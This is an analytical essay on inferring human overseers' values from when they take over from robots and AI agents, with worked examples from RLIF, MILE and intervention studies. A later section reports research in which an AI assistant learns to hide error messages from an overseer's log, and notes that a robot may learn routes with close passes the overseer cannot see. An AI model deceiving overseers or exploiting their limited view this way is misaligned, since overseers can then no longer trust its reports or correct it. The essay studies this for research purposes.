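An inconsistent overseer lets a few of these approaches continue. If A makes a fresh judgment at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 m, with takeover chances of 16%, 50% and 84%, only 0.84 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 7% of approaches reach 0.4 m. Those approaches are probably not typical, because if A was looking at a phone at 0.8 m, A may well still be looking at it at 0.4 m. The recorded takeover rate at 0.4 m would then be too low, and A would seem more tolerant of very close passes than A is.

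All of this assumes that the analyst uses the right quantity to measure distance from the boundary. In the real takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues examined, the value of the robot's action relative to the best action was nearly the same when people intervened as when they didn't. Those takeovers suggest that overseers react to stalled progress instead. If so, an action that looks close to the boundary on its own may be far from it, and a robot that has been stuck for a while may be close even though its current action is harmless.

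### What distant observations are good for

Passes far from the boundary can reveal lapses of attention. When alert, A takes over in 99.9% of passes at 0.2 m. If A took over in only 95% of the logged passes at that distance, a likely explanation is that A isn't watching about 5% of the time. Such lapses are invisible near the boundary, because a missed takeover there looks like an ordinary choice not to take over.

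Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem. *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out that nobody can tell from a single wrong answer whether the person was paying attention, but that lapses lower the success rate on even the easiest trials. In a test with two possible answers, a 5% lapse rate lowers it only to 97.5%, since a guess is right half the time. An inattentive overseer does nothing, so the same lapse rate would lower the takeover rate in the clearest cases to 95%. The article also describes "catch trials", which are made easy solely to estimate the lapse rate. Procedures that concentrate on the threshold typically lack this information. In a study of vision in mice, *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, the experimenters estimated lapses from lights about sixteen times as intense as those they used for the threshold.

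Ignoring lapses distorts the other estimates. If A misses 10% of takeovers through inattention, the clearance at which A takes over half the time falls from 0.80 m to 0.77 m, so A looks slightly more lenient. The error in the steepness can be much larger. If an analyst knows that the boundary is at 0.8 m but fits a 95% takeover rate at 0.2 m without allowing for lapses, they have to set σ to 0.36 instead of 0.2, which lowers the estimated weight on clearance from 5 per metre to 2.7.

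In the simulations in *Psychophysics with children*, fitting the whole response curve gave less biased thresholds than two common shortcuts when participants lapsed. This held even when the fit assumed no lapses and there were no catch trials. The real participants had 16 catch trials each, which is too few to measure a low lapse rate for any one person, and most made no errors. A test team needs 59 passes at very close range, presumably with a dummy, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lapse from an overseer who lapses 5% of the time.

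But a missed takeover at 0.2 m doesn't prove the overseer was inattentive. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* argues that some apparent lapses are attempts to try out the other option, and notes that errors on the easiest trials may come from poor perception or from a strategy that changes over time. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* attributes some apparent lapses to the influence of earlier trials. For example, an overseer who has just watched fifty good passes may be slow to believe the next one is bad.

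Distant passes can also show that the model is missing something. If A takes over at 1.4 m far more often than once in 741 passes, A is probably objecting to something other than clearance, such as speed. And if the robot sometimes leaves 2.5 m by swerving into the road, A will take over from those passes too. There is then a second boundary on the far side of the reference action, and an analyst who looked only around 0.8 m would miss it.

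## Experiments with simulated overseers

An analyst who estimates a person's tolerance at 0.7 cannot check the estimate, because the true figure exists only in the person's head. A simulated overseer is a program that decides when to take over, so its makers know its action values, tolerance and reference action exactly. They could give a learning method only the takeovers and measure how much of this information it recovers.

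The main studies train a machine on a simulated overseer's takeovers and then measure how well it does its task, rather than whether it learned the overseer's values. Spencer and colleagues came closer when they tested Expert Intervention Learning, because they scored the car by its value gap on the simulated expert's own scale, but that score still measures the car's driving.

### Takeovers as the reward

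RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, trains a machine on the −1 and 0 labels. In the simulations, a reference value function scores the actions, and a separate expert policy controls the machine after a takeover. The overseer takes over with probability β, typically 0.95, when the value gap exceeds δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise.

This randomness is less informative than the bell curve in the probit model, because the chance of a takeover jumps from 5% to 95% at the boundary and is the same at every distance beyond it. Takeover frequencies therefore can't be used to measure the size of a gap, and even unlimited data would reveal only the boundary. The randomness does little harm to training, though. A machine that stays inside the boundary triggers takeovers on 5% of its steps and one that stays outside triggers them on 95%, so staying inside is still the best way to avoid them,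 as it is for any β above one half.

Luo and colleagues found a relative threshold effective in practice. Their overseer takes over when α times the value of the expert's action exceeds the value of the machine's action, with α around 0.97. With this threshold, adding a constant to all the overseer's values changes when they take over, whereas it has no effect under the plain rule. Suppose an overseer values a clearance of d metres at d and would steer to leave 1.5 m. They take over when the machine would leave less than 0.97 × 1.5 ≈ 1.46 m. If we add 10 to all their values, they take over below about 1.16 m instead.

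As long as all values are positive, the relative rule is the plain rule in disguise. Taking logarithms of αV(s,r) > V(s,a) gives

ln V(s,r) − ln V(s,a) > −ln α,

which is a value-gap rule with logarithmic values and a constant tolerance of −ln α. An overseer with V = d and α = 0.533 takes over below 0.8 m on the pavement and below 0.53 m in the 1.0 m corridor. An analyst who assumes a constant tolerance would conclude that each centimetre matters more to this overseer at close range, although they value every centimetre equally.

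### The guarantee

The bound that Luo and colleagues prove concerns a policy's shortfall, the difference in total reward between it and the best possible policy. If the machine succeeds in minimising takeovers, then

shortfall of the trained policy ≤ min(shortfall of the reference policy, shortfall of the expert) + δε/(1 − γ).

The reference policy is the policy on which the overseer's judgments are based. ε is the share of steps on which the trained policy acts differently from the expert or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later count γ times as much. The proof assumes that β is above one half and that the expert's actions would not trigger a takeover.

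The last term accounts for the machine losing up to δ on each step where it acts differently without triggering a takeover. With γ = 0.9, the steps of a long run add up to ten full ones. If δ = 0.7 and the machine acts differently half the time, the term is 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5. If the overseer tolerated half as much loss, it would be 1.75. The same analysis gives DAgger, the rival method that copies the expert, a bound without the minimum. RLIF's guarantee is therefore never weaker than DAgger's, and it is stronger when the overseer is better at judging actions than at steering.

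### What the scores measure

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation on a two-legged walker, a hopper and a robot hand that turns a pen to a target position. For comparison, they also ran it with takeovers at random moments. The pen scores below are success rates in percent. For the other tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Timing of takeovers | Strongest expert | Weakest expert | Average of three experts |
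|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | value-based | 88.5 | 64.0 | 77.8 |
| Pen | random | 42.9 | 28.3 | 35.1 |
| Walker | value-based | 109.0 | 102.9 | 103.8 |
| Walker | random | 106.5 | 19.1 | 67.1 |
| Hopper | value-based | 109.2 | 108.0 | 108.5 |
| Hopper | random | 93.8 | 75.1 | 90.9 |

The timing of the takeovers helps. With value-based timing, the walker scored 102.9 even when the expert that took over scored only about 20 on its own. Methods that copy the expert can't outperform it by this much, and HG-DAgger, one such method, scored 11.9 with the same expert.

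But with the strongest expert on the walker, random takeovers did almost as well as value-based ones, even though their timing carries no information about which of the machine's actions were bad. The random-takeover scores there roughly follow the skill of the three experts, at 106.5, 75.6 and 19.1 for experts of about 110, 70 and 20. The machine probably learned to copy them. Only the machine's own steps can come just before a takeover, so only its actions are labelled −1. The machine also started with ten recorded expert runs on the walker, and fifty on each of the other tasks, all labelled 0. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the machine learned anything from the timing of the takeovers. The difference between the value-based and random scores is better evidence.

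A low score doesn't show that the takeovers lacked information, either. Luo and colleagues also tested another learning algorithm, IQL, with both kinds of takeover. On the walker, it averaged 38.5 with value-based takeovers and 50.4 with random ones.

They also varied the quality of the overseer's judgment on the walker by training the reference value function on data from experts of different skill:

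| Expert who steers | Judgment from a 10% expert | From a 60% expert | From a 110% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110% | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| About 20% | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

When the takeovers are well judged, the expert's steering hardly affects the scores. When they are poorly judged, the scores fall, and Luo and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that RLIF depends on well-judged takeovers. But the scores are hard to interpret as a test of whether the machine recovers the overseer's values, because they come from the benchmark's own reward, and a poor judge uses a different standard. A machine that served such a judge perfectly would therefore score low.

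One experiment by Luo and colleagues compared learned values with true ones. In a 6 × 6 grid, a machine had to get from one corner to the opposite one. Each square on the best route had a hidden cost of at most 0.1, and every other square cost between 0.1 and 1. The overseer supervised five runs per round. After 20 rounds, the machine's learned values were high along the route and low elsewhere, and its policy matched the best one on the path from start to goal. But its values differed from the true ones, as Luo and colleagues note. This is expected because, under the −1 and 0 labels, the learned value of a square is minus the number of takeovers expected from there, with later ones counting less. If the overseer always prevents a move to either of two squares, the labels are the same whether those squares cost 0.2 or 0.9.

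The method also works on real robots. A person watched a robot arm fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and took control by touching a 3D mouse. The arm started from five imperfect demonstrations and succeeded in all its test trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it reached a 95% success rate in seven rounds. These results are impressive for practical purposes, but nobody knew the operator's values, so the learned values could not be checked.

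### A model of the overseer

MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, goes further than RLIF because it models why the overseer takes over. It uses a probit formula for the probability of a takeover, Φ(expected value gap − c), where c is the effort of taking over. It also models how the overseer steers. The overseer has an action in mind and chooses better actions more often, so the probability of action a is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s.

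The chance of a takeover in that situation is an average over the actions the overseer might have in mind. If they take over, they carry out the action they had in mind, and the robot records it as a correction.

The difficulty is that nobody has Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this with a property of the exponential rule. Write π(a) for the probability that the overseer chooses a. When we take the logarithm of π(a)/π(a′), the sum that makes the probabilities add to one cancels, which leaves

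ln π(a) − ln π(a′) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

Differences in log-probability can therefore replace differences in value in the takeover formula. The robot then needs to learn only how the overseer would act, and the network that models this also serves as the robot's own policy. A second network models what the overseer expects the robot to do. Training fits both networks to the takeovers and also fits the policy network to the corrections, with equal weight on the two aims. Because the formula gives a takeover probability for every step, steps without a takeover also contribute to training.

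In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık set the tolerance c and the spread σ of the bell curve by hand for each task, because log-probabilities vary in scale from one policy to another. In simulation, they also tuned c to keep takeovers below 30%. Their settings range from c = 3 and σ = 1 for a lunar-landing game to c = 75 and σ = 175 for a peg task. If an overseer expects the robot to do exactly as well as they would, the model gives a takeover chance of Φ(−3) = 0.1% in the game and Φ(−75/175) = 33% in the peg task. This large difference in the overseer's assumed character comes from the researchers' settings, not from any overseer's behaviour.

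The analyst also doesn't know what the overseer expects the robot to do. Suppose one overseer of the delivery robot has a tolerance of 0.7 and expects a pass at 0.8 m, while another has a tolerance of 0.3 and expects 1.2 m. Both value clearance at d and would steer at 1.5 m. Each expects a gap equal to their tolerance, so each takes over half the time, although one is lenient and distrustful and the other is strict and trusting. The analyst needs outside information about their expectations to tell them apart. In the simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık trained the overseer's expectation on 100 runs of the robot's initial policy. With real people, they showed each person three runs of the robot and used the same runs to initialise the network that represents the person's expectation.

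### How MILE performed

In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with five other methods on the landing game and three robot-arm tasks. They gave MILE 15 supervised runs on each arm task and 5 on the game, and let the other methods train until they had seen as many takeovers. MILE had the highest success rate on every task, tied with three methods on the game and with RLIF on peg insertion. On two of the arm tasks, they also let MILE retrain after every run. Within ten rounds it matched the expert who had been taking over, and it then surpassed the expert.

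A person then supervised a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the comparison methods improved little.

Their study with ten participants, aged 20 to 28, used the same block task. Each person supervised five runs in one experiment and five rounds of two runs in another, and was not told how often to take over. MILE's model predicted the takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. It also did better than always predicting no takeover, which would be right about 60–70% of the time, since people took over around 30–40% of the time. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

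This is evidence that the model captures something about when people step in. But overseers A, B and C show that an analyst can predict takeovers well without separating an overseer's values from their tolerance.

### What corrections add

MILE's log-probability trick suggests a way to recover more about an overseer's values than takeovers alone reveal, but its formula assumes we know how random both the takeovers and the corrections are. If we know neither, we can work out what is still recoverable.

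Let κ be the spread of the corrections, so that the overseer steers to action a with probability proportional to exp(V(s,a)/κ). A large κ means that they often settle for less than the best action. For simplicity, suppose they decide whether to take over by comparing the robot's actual action with their best one. Then

ln π(a) − ln π(a′) = [V(s,a) − V(s,a′)]/κ.

Unlimited corrections therefore reveal every value gap within a situation as a multiple of κ, as well as the reference action, which is the most frequent correction.

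Write g for the gap between the reference action and the robot's action in units of κ. The takeover formula becomes

P(takeover) = Φ((κ/σ)g − t/σ).

The analyst now knows g, so takeover rates at two different gaps are enough to find κ/σ and t/σ. Dividing t/σ by κ/σ gives t/κ.

Suppose A's corrections have a spread of κ = 0.25. A steers to a 1.5 m clearance e¹ = 2.7 times as often as to 1.25 m and e² = 7.4 times as often as to 1.0 m, so the analyst learns that those two clearances are worse than 1.5 m by 1κ and 2κ. In the same way, the analyst learns that 0.8 m is worse than 1.5 m by 2.8κ and 0.6 m by 3.6κ. A takes over in 50% of passes at 0.8 m, so the tolerance is 2.8κ. The rate rises to 84% at 0.6 m, which is one noise unit past the tolerance, so σ is 3.6κ − 2.8κ = 0.8κ.

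C most often steers to 2.0 m and turns out to have a tolerance of 4.8κ, so the analyst can now tell C from A without a corridor. D's corrections follow a different pattern from A's. For A, dropping from 1.5 m to 1.0 m lowers V twice as much as dropping to 1.25 m, but for D it lowers V 2.5 times as much. The analyst still can't tell B from A if B's corrections are also ten times as spread out. Multiplying V, t, σ and κ by the same number changes neither the takeovers nor the corrections, so there is still no absolute unit.

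MILE could therefore set κ to 1 as a harmless choice of unit and then estimate c and σ from the data, but fixing all three is an assumption. If an analyst set σ = κ for A, the takeovers would imply that 0.6 m is worse than 0.8 m by one unit, while the corrections would imply a difference of 0.8 units. A method fitted to both could not match both exactly.

The calculation can also be used to test its assumptions. At 0.4 m, A's gap is 4.4κ, so the formula predicts a takeover rate of Φ(2) = 98%. If the observed rate at a third clearance didn't match the formula's prediction, at least one assumption would be wrong.

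All this depends on why corrections vary. An overseer who always steered to exactly 1.5 m would reveal only the reference action. Another might aim at 1.5 m every time but miss because the remote control is clumsy. If those misses followed a bell curve, dropping to 1.0 m would seem four times as bad as dropping to 1.25 m, whatever the overseer valued. Corrections towards bad actions are also rare. Overseer A steers to 0.2 m only once for every 181 times at 1.5 m, so the differences in value that matter most in an emergency would take the most data to measure. Finally, a correction starts from wherever the robot has got to, so it shows what the overseer would do from there, which may differ from what they would have done if they had been in control all along.

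### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Whether any of this matters depends on how the inferred values will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that understanding a person requires inferring their true preferences, but merely copying their behaviour does not. They build on the test of Skalse and colleagues, which checks whether all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer for a given use.

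Anything computed from the data therefore has the same ambiguity. If takeovers don't settle what to do about the parked van, training a neural network on them doesn't settle it either, even if the network gives a definite answer. The extra information in that answer must have come from somewhere else, such as the network's starting weights or a set of demonstrations.

Skalse and Abate apply the test to a person's own actions. Their results bear on MILE because corrections that follow the exponential rule are a sample of such actions. They prove that, with enough data from every situation, actions that follow this rule determine the reward function well enough to rank all policies correctly in the environment where the person acted. Perfectly consistent actions are enough to find the best policy but, except in a trivial case, don't generally determine how to rank the others.

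These guarantees fail when the environment changes. Suppose that mounting the kerb gives the delivery robot a 10% chance of tipping over. One overseer assigns a penalty of 10 to tipping and doesn't otherwise mind the kerb, while another assigns a penalty of 1 to mounting the kerb and doesn't mind tipping. Both expect a penalty of 1, so they act identically. If engineers then build a sturdier robot that tips only 1% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 for the first overseer and stays at 1 for the second. Skalse and Abate prove that if the chances of different outcomes change in even one situation, two reward functions that fit the original data can be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. The same is true in almost any environment if the discount factor changes. A particular method may do better than these worst cases, but the data can't guarantee that it will.

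Most of these experiments test the machine on the same task in the same environment, where ambiguity about the overseer's values is most likely to be harmless. If every set of values that fits the takeovers leads to an equally good policy there, a high success rate can't show which set the machine has learned. A test in an environment that works differently would be more informative.

Errors in the model of the overseer also matter more for some uses than for others. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who assumes the exponential rule but has the wrong κ will still rank policies correctly. Any other departure from the rule can make the ranking wrong, which is a serious limitation because people steer imperfectly for many reasons. If the analyst only wants to find the best policy, it is enough that the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

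### Testing a method on its own rule

Korkmaz and Bıyık had their simulated overseers take over according to MILE's own model. Their experiments therefore show that the method can learn from little data if the model is right, but can't test whether it is. Luo and colleagues used much the same rule for their simulated overseers as in their proof, although RLIF's training doesn't rely on the exact formula.

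Comparing results across studies is difficult for the same reason. RLIF did very well in its original experiments but was mostly unreliable in the simulations with MILE. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that it had too few samples in the simulations, which is plausible, since it originally trained on 100 rounds of five runs. But the overseer's rule also changed, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the rule and how much to the number of samples.

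Other studies use a different rule. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) simulated a driving expert that takes over when it would have chosen the machine's action with a probability below 0.05. If the expert chose among a few actions by the exponential rule, this would be a value-gap rule with a tolerance of κ ln(p/0.05), where p is the probability of its best action. The tolerance would be 2.8κ where p is 0.8 and 2.1κ where p is 0.4, so the expert would tolerate a larger gap when it was surer of what to do. Their method trains a value network to give +1 to the expert's actions and −1 to the actions the expert interrupted. These targets are a convention and don't distinguish a slightly bad action from a disastrous one. Peng and colleagues judge the result by how often the car arrives, crashes or needs a takeover, which suits their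 purpose. They test on 50 driving scenes that the car hadn't trained on, but the way the car moves stays the same.

If the analyst's model assumes a different takeover rule from the one the overseer follows, the estimate of the overseer's values can depend on how the robot behaved. Suppose an overseer follows the rule from RLIF, with a 95% chance of a takeover when clearance is below 0.8 m and a 5% chance when it is above, and the analyst fits a probit model with σ = 1. If all the robot's passes are at 0.6 m or 1.0 m, the estimated weight on clearance is 8.2 per metre. If they are at 0.2 m or 1.4 m, the takeover rates are the same but the estimate is 2.7 per metre. The model fits the rates perfectly in both cases, but the overseer appears to care a third as much about clearance in the second, only because the robot's passes are more spread out.

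To test recovery properly, an experiment would give the simulated overseer one rule and the learning method another, then compare the estimated gaps and tolerance with the true ones. It could also pose choices that never arose in training, such as the parked van, and check the answers against the overseer's values. The difference between the two rules should resemble the way people differ from the model. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that people depart from the simulated value-gap rule.

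## Experiments with people who take over from machines

The estimates so far assume that overseers follow the value-gap rule and react to the machine's current action. Researchers can test this assumption by recording when people take over. The most direct test, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, found little support for it.

### What eight people reacted to

Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They watched the arm from two camera angles and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs totaled about 200,000 time steps, and a human was in control for about 40,000 of them.

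The researchers could not measure the participants' values directly, so they trained a separate policy on each task and used its learned value function instead. The policy earned a reward only for success, so the value of a situation is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps still needed to succeed and γ is the discount factor, 0.99.

Contrary to the value-gap rule, the gap in value between the robot's action and the best action was nearly the same whether or not people took over. Instead, people tended to take over after the value had levelled off or dropped over the last few steps. This held for every participant and task.

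The measure may explain part of this result. One poor action usually adds only a few steps, and each step of delay lowers the value by just 1%. An action that turns 2 remaining steps into 6 triples the time left but lowers the value by only 4%. A single bad action therefore causes only a small relative drop in value, while losses over several steps add up. The instructions may also have contributed. The study describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making insufficient progress. If they heard similar words beforehand, they would have looked for stalls.

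A more basic problem is that the values are the trained function's, not necessarily the participants'. Depending on the participant, the function scored the human's action above the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In the rest, the value gap was zero or negative, so a person with those values who followed the value-gap rule would not have taken over.

Some of these corrections were probably clumsy, since 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from success. Others may have followed a different plan. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that the robot can grasp an object from the left or the right, and a function trained on one approach may give a low score to a person attempting the other. Participants may also have disliked jerky movements, which a reward for success doesn't penalize. The study shows that takeovers didn't follow the trained function's value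 gaps, but they could still have followed the participants' own.

### A rule based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a rule that looks back k steps:

P(takeover) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here s_t is the current situation and δ is a threshold on progress. They searched for the single pair of k and δ that best predicted the human takeovers across all tasks and participants. Their simulations use k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377.

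The negative threshold is surprising. A robot that stands still makes zero progress, which is above −0.158, so the fitted rule doesn't count it as stalled. The rule counts a robot as stalled only if the value falls, for example from 0.80 to 0.64 over nine steps, which means that success is about 22 steps further away. That sounds more like dropping the object than getting stuck.

On held-out data, the progress rule predicted takeovers better than the value-gap rule, but neither did well:

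| Rule | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value gap | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

In 1,000 steps with 84 takeovers, the progress rule would predict 290 takeovers and get 51 right. The value-gap rule would predict 331 and get 38 right, compared with 28 for the same number of random guesses. The value of the current action therefore helps predict when people take over, but recent progress helps more, and most of what prompts a takeover is in neither rule.

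The researchers also tested whether simulated overseers that follow the progress rule can replace people when comparing learning methods. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, in 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. Simulated overseers that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking. Those that followed the value-gap rule or took over at random produced rankings that matched the human one less closely.

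Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck, although two of the six were versions of the researchers' own method. The match is good evidence that the progress rule helps engineers choose an algorithm, but not evidence about overseers' values, because overseers with different values can behave identically.

### Which confounds return

With the fitted threshold, takeovers are most likely when

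V(s_{t−9}) − V(s_t) > 0.158.

This is the value-gap rule with a tolerance of 0.158, except that it uses the situation nine steps earlier instead of the reference action. The unit of value is still arbitrary, and, as with RLIF's simulated overseers, takeover frequencies don't show how large a setback was.

High standards and leniency can again be confused if people compare progress with what they expected. Suppose one overseer expects the delivery robot to cover 8 m in ten seconds and tolerates a shortfall of 6 m, while another expects 3 m and tolerates a shortfall of 1 m. Both take over when the robot covers less than 2 m, just as overseers A and C both take over below 0.8 m.

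There is also a new confound between the length of the window and the threshold. If the robot always loses value at a steady rate, an overseer who looks back 9 steps and tolerates a loss of 0.158 behaves like one who looks back 18 steps and tolerates a loss of 0.316. The analyst can tell the two overseers apart only if the robot's progress is uneven.

The progress rule would make takeovers more informative in one respect. It compares two situations, so takeovers can reveal which one the overseer prefers, which they can't under the value-gap rule. If the overseer would rather have the robot on the pavement than in the road, a swerve into the road counts as a loss and may trigger a takeover. But a preference for sunshine over rain would usually stay hidden, because the weather rarely changes within nine steps.

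### A larger study of timing

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people. Each participant watched a real robot arm make 64 attempts to put shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm off course at any time. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed planned paths, some deliberately wrong.

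The researchers trained one neural network to predict the first correction in each attempt from seven features of the motion, and another to predict it from a single feature, how much each step lengthened the total path to the hole. For someone who cares only about short paths, that feature amounts to the value gap of the step. The seven-feature network predicted better, so people seem to react to more than inefficiency. But when the data included later corrections, removing path length from the seven features made the predictions worse, so the quality of individual steps also seems to matter.

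Removing the distance to the hole improved the predictions in most comparisons. This fits poorly with a simple progress rule, although the network may have been able to infer progress from the other features. Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the robot's history as well as its current state. Their conclusion is plausible, but both networks received the whole history, so comparing them mainly shows that several features matter.

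### What a wrong rule does to the estimates

An analyst who assumes the wrong takeover rule can get even the direction of a preference wrong. Suppose an overseer doesn't care about clearance, but takes over in 90% of passes where the delivery robot stalls and 2% of the others. The robot stalls in 5% of passes at 0.8 m and 40% of passes at 1.4 m, because it often keeps its distance by stopping to wait. The overseer then takes over in 6.4% of passes at 0.8 m and 37.2% at 1.4 m. A probit model with σ = 1 gives clearance a weight of about −2 per metre, as if the overseer wanted the robot to pass closer to people.

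Delay causes a different error. Suppose overseer A decides to take over at 0.8 m but needs half a second to act, while the robot drifts towards a pedestrian at 0.4 m/s. The log records the takeover at 0.6 m, and an analyst who knows that A would steer at 1.5 m infers a tolerance of 0.9 instead of 0.7. If the robot drifts at 0.8 m/s, the same delay puts the takeover at 0.4 m. An analyst who assumes a constant tolerance would then conclude that A likes speed, and that each extra metre per second makes up for the loss of half a metre of clearance. An overseer with the same delay who disliked speed by the same amount would appear indifferent to it.

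An overseer's expectations about the robot can also be mistaken for tolerance, as in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could intervene once per recording by giving the robot a point to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced users. Since everyone saw the same recordings, the robot's behaviour can't explain the difference. The statistical test seems to treat each person's four interventions as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests.

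Jiang and colleagues think that the more experienced users waited because they knew the robot might free itself. One intermediate user said they had waited 10 to 20 seconds for that reason. This could mislead an analyst. Suppose a user loses 10 points if the robot stays stuck, and two users, a novice and an experienced one, both tolerate an expected loss of up to 4. The novice sees a 20% chance that the robot will free itself, expects to lose 8, and takes over. The experienced user sees a 70% chance, expects to lose 3, and waits. An analyst who ignores the chance of recovery will assume that both users expected to lose 10, and will conclude that the experienced user tolerates an expected loss of at least 10.

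People's expectations of a robot can affect when they take over, in ways that are hard to predict. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which describes the experiment behind the 3,585 corrections, reports that people tended to intervene earlier when the robot seemed more competent, sometimes unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would trust a competent robot and might realise too late that it was failing. If overseers also intervene earlier as a robot learns and seems more competent, they will seem to become stricter during training even if their values stay the same.

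### What the overseer cannot see

Limited sight has a similar effect. If a camera makes every clearance look 20 cm wider, A will take over only when the actual clearance is below 0.6 m. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, the log may show a clearance of 0.3 m and no takeover, although A would have been horrified had they seen the pedestrian.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how partial observation affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program infers a reward function from a person's choices between two stretches of behaviour. In the paper's model, the person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose the stretch with the higher expected value under that belief. If the program assumes the person saw everything, it learns how good each stretch looked to them.

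In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the person reads. Suppose a failed installation is worth −3 to the person if the error is visible and −4 if it is hidden, while not trying is worth 0. The person sees a log with no message and thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure, so they value it at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. The program then assigns −0.4 to hidden failures and −3 to visible ones, and the assistant learns to hide its errors.

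Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The machine looks better by making the person overestimate it more. They also describe overjustification, in which the machine gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by filling the log with details the person doesn't want. Suppose what happened fully determines what the person sees. They prove that a policy that is best by the inferred values but not by the true ones must then do at least one of these, compared with a truly optimal policy that is not best by the inferred values.

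The obvious remedy is to model the person's beliefs, but the program has to get them right. If it is given that not trying is worth 0 and uses the correct figure of 10% for the person's belief, it can recover the value of a hidden failure as −0.4/0.1 = −4. If it uses 5% instead, it will infer −8, and if it uses 20%, it will infer −2. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity. In this example, though, underestimating the belief by five percentage points doubles the estimate.

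Even knowing a person's beliefs exactly may not be enough to infer their values. A successful installation looks the same to them whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so their choices reveal only the average of the values they place on the two cases, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they consider the cases equally likely and the average is 5, the values could be 5 and 5 or 1 and 9. In four simulated cases, a program that ignored the person's limited view never found the best policy, while one given the person's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck.

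The same reasoning applies to takeovers. A robot trained to avoid them gets no penalty for close passes that the overseer can't see, so it may learn to prefer routes with such passes if they are shorter.

### Records from deployed agents

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, now produce such records on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users can approve each action beforehand, or approve everything automatically and interrupt when they object. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it stops.

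| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Between August and December, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

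These rates depend on value gaps and noise as well as tolerance, so the first set of figures doesn't establish that users become stricter, and the second doesn't establish that staff became more lenient. Under the probit model, a rise from 5% to 9% means that the typical value gap minus the tolerance, measured in noise units, rose by 0.3. The tolerance may have fallen by that amount, or the gaps may have grown because experienced users attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests is possible. A 23% increase in the noise scale would have the same effect.

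The change in how users supervise could also explain the whole rise. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action, because they can refuse a bad one beforehand, and 21% when approval is automatic. If sessions are equally long and 20% of them use automatic approval, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If 40% use it, the rate is 9%. The 1% and 21% are invented, but Anthropic gives the same explanation in general terms. It also notes that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since others will have given up before then.

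People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than objecting to its current action. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, it attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. An analyst who scored every interruption as −1 would penalize the agent even when it had given the user enough help.

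Developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reported intervening mainly when an agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. Such departures can build up over many actions that each look harmless. The autonomy developers reported giving agents varied much more between people than between kinds of work. If their tolerance for departures varies in the same way, records pooled across developers will partly reflect who was using the agent.

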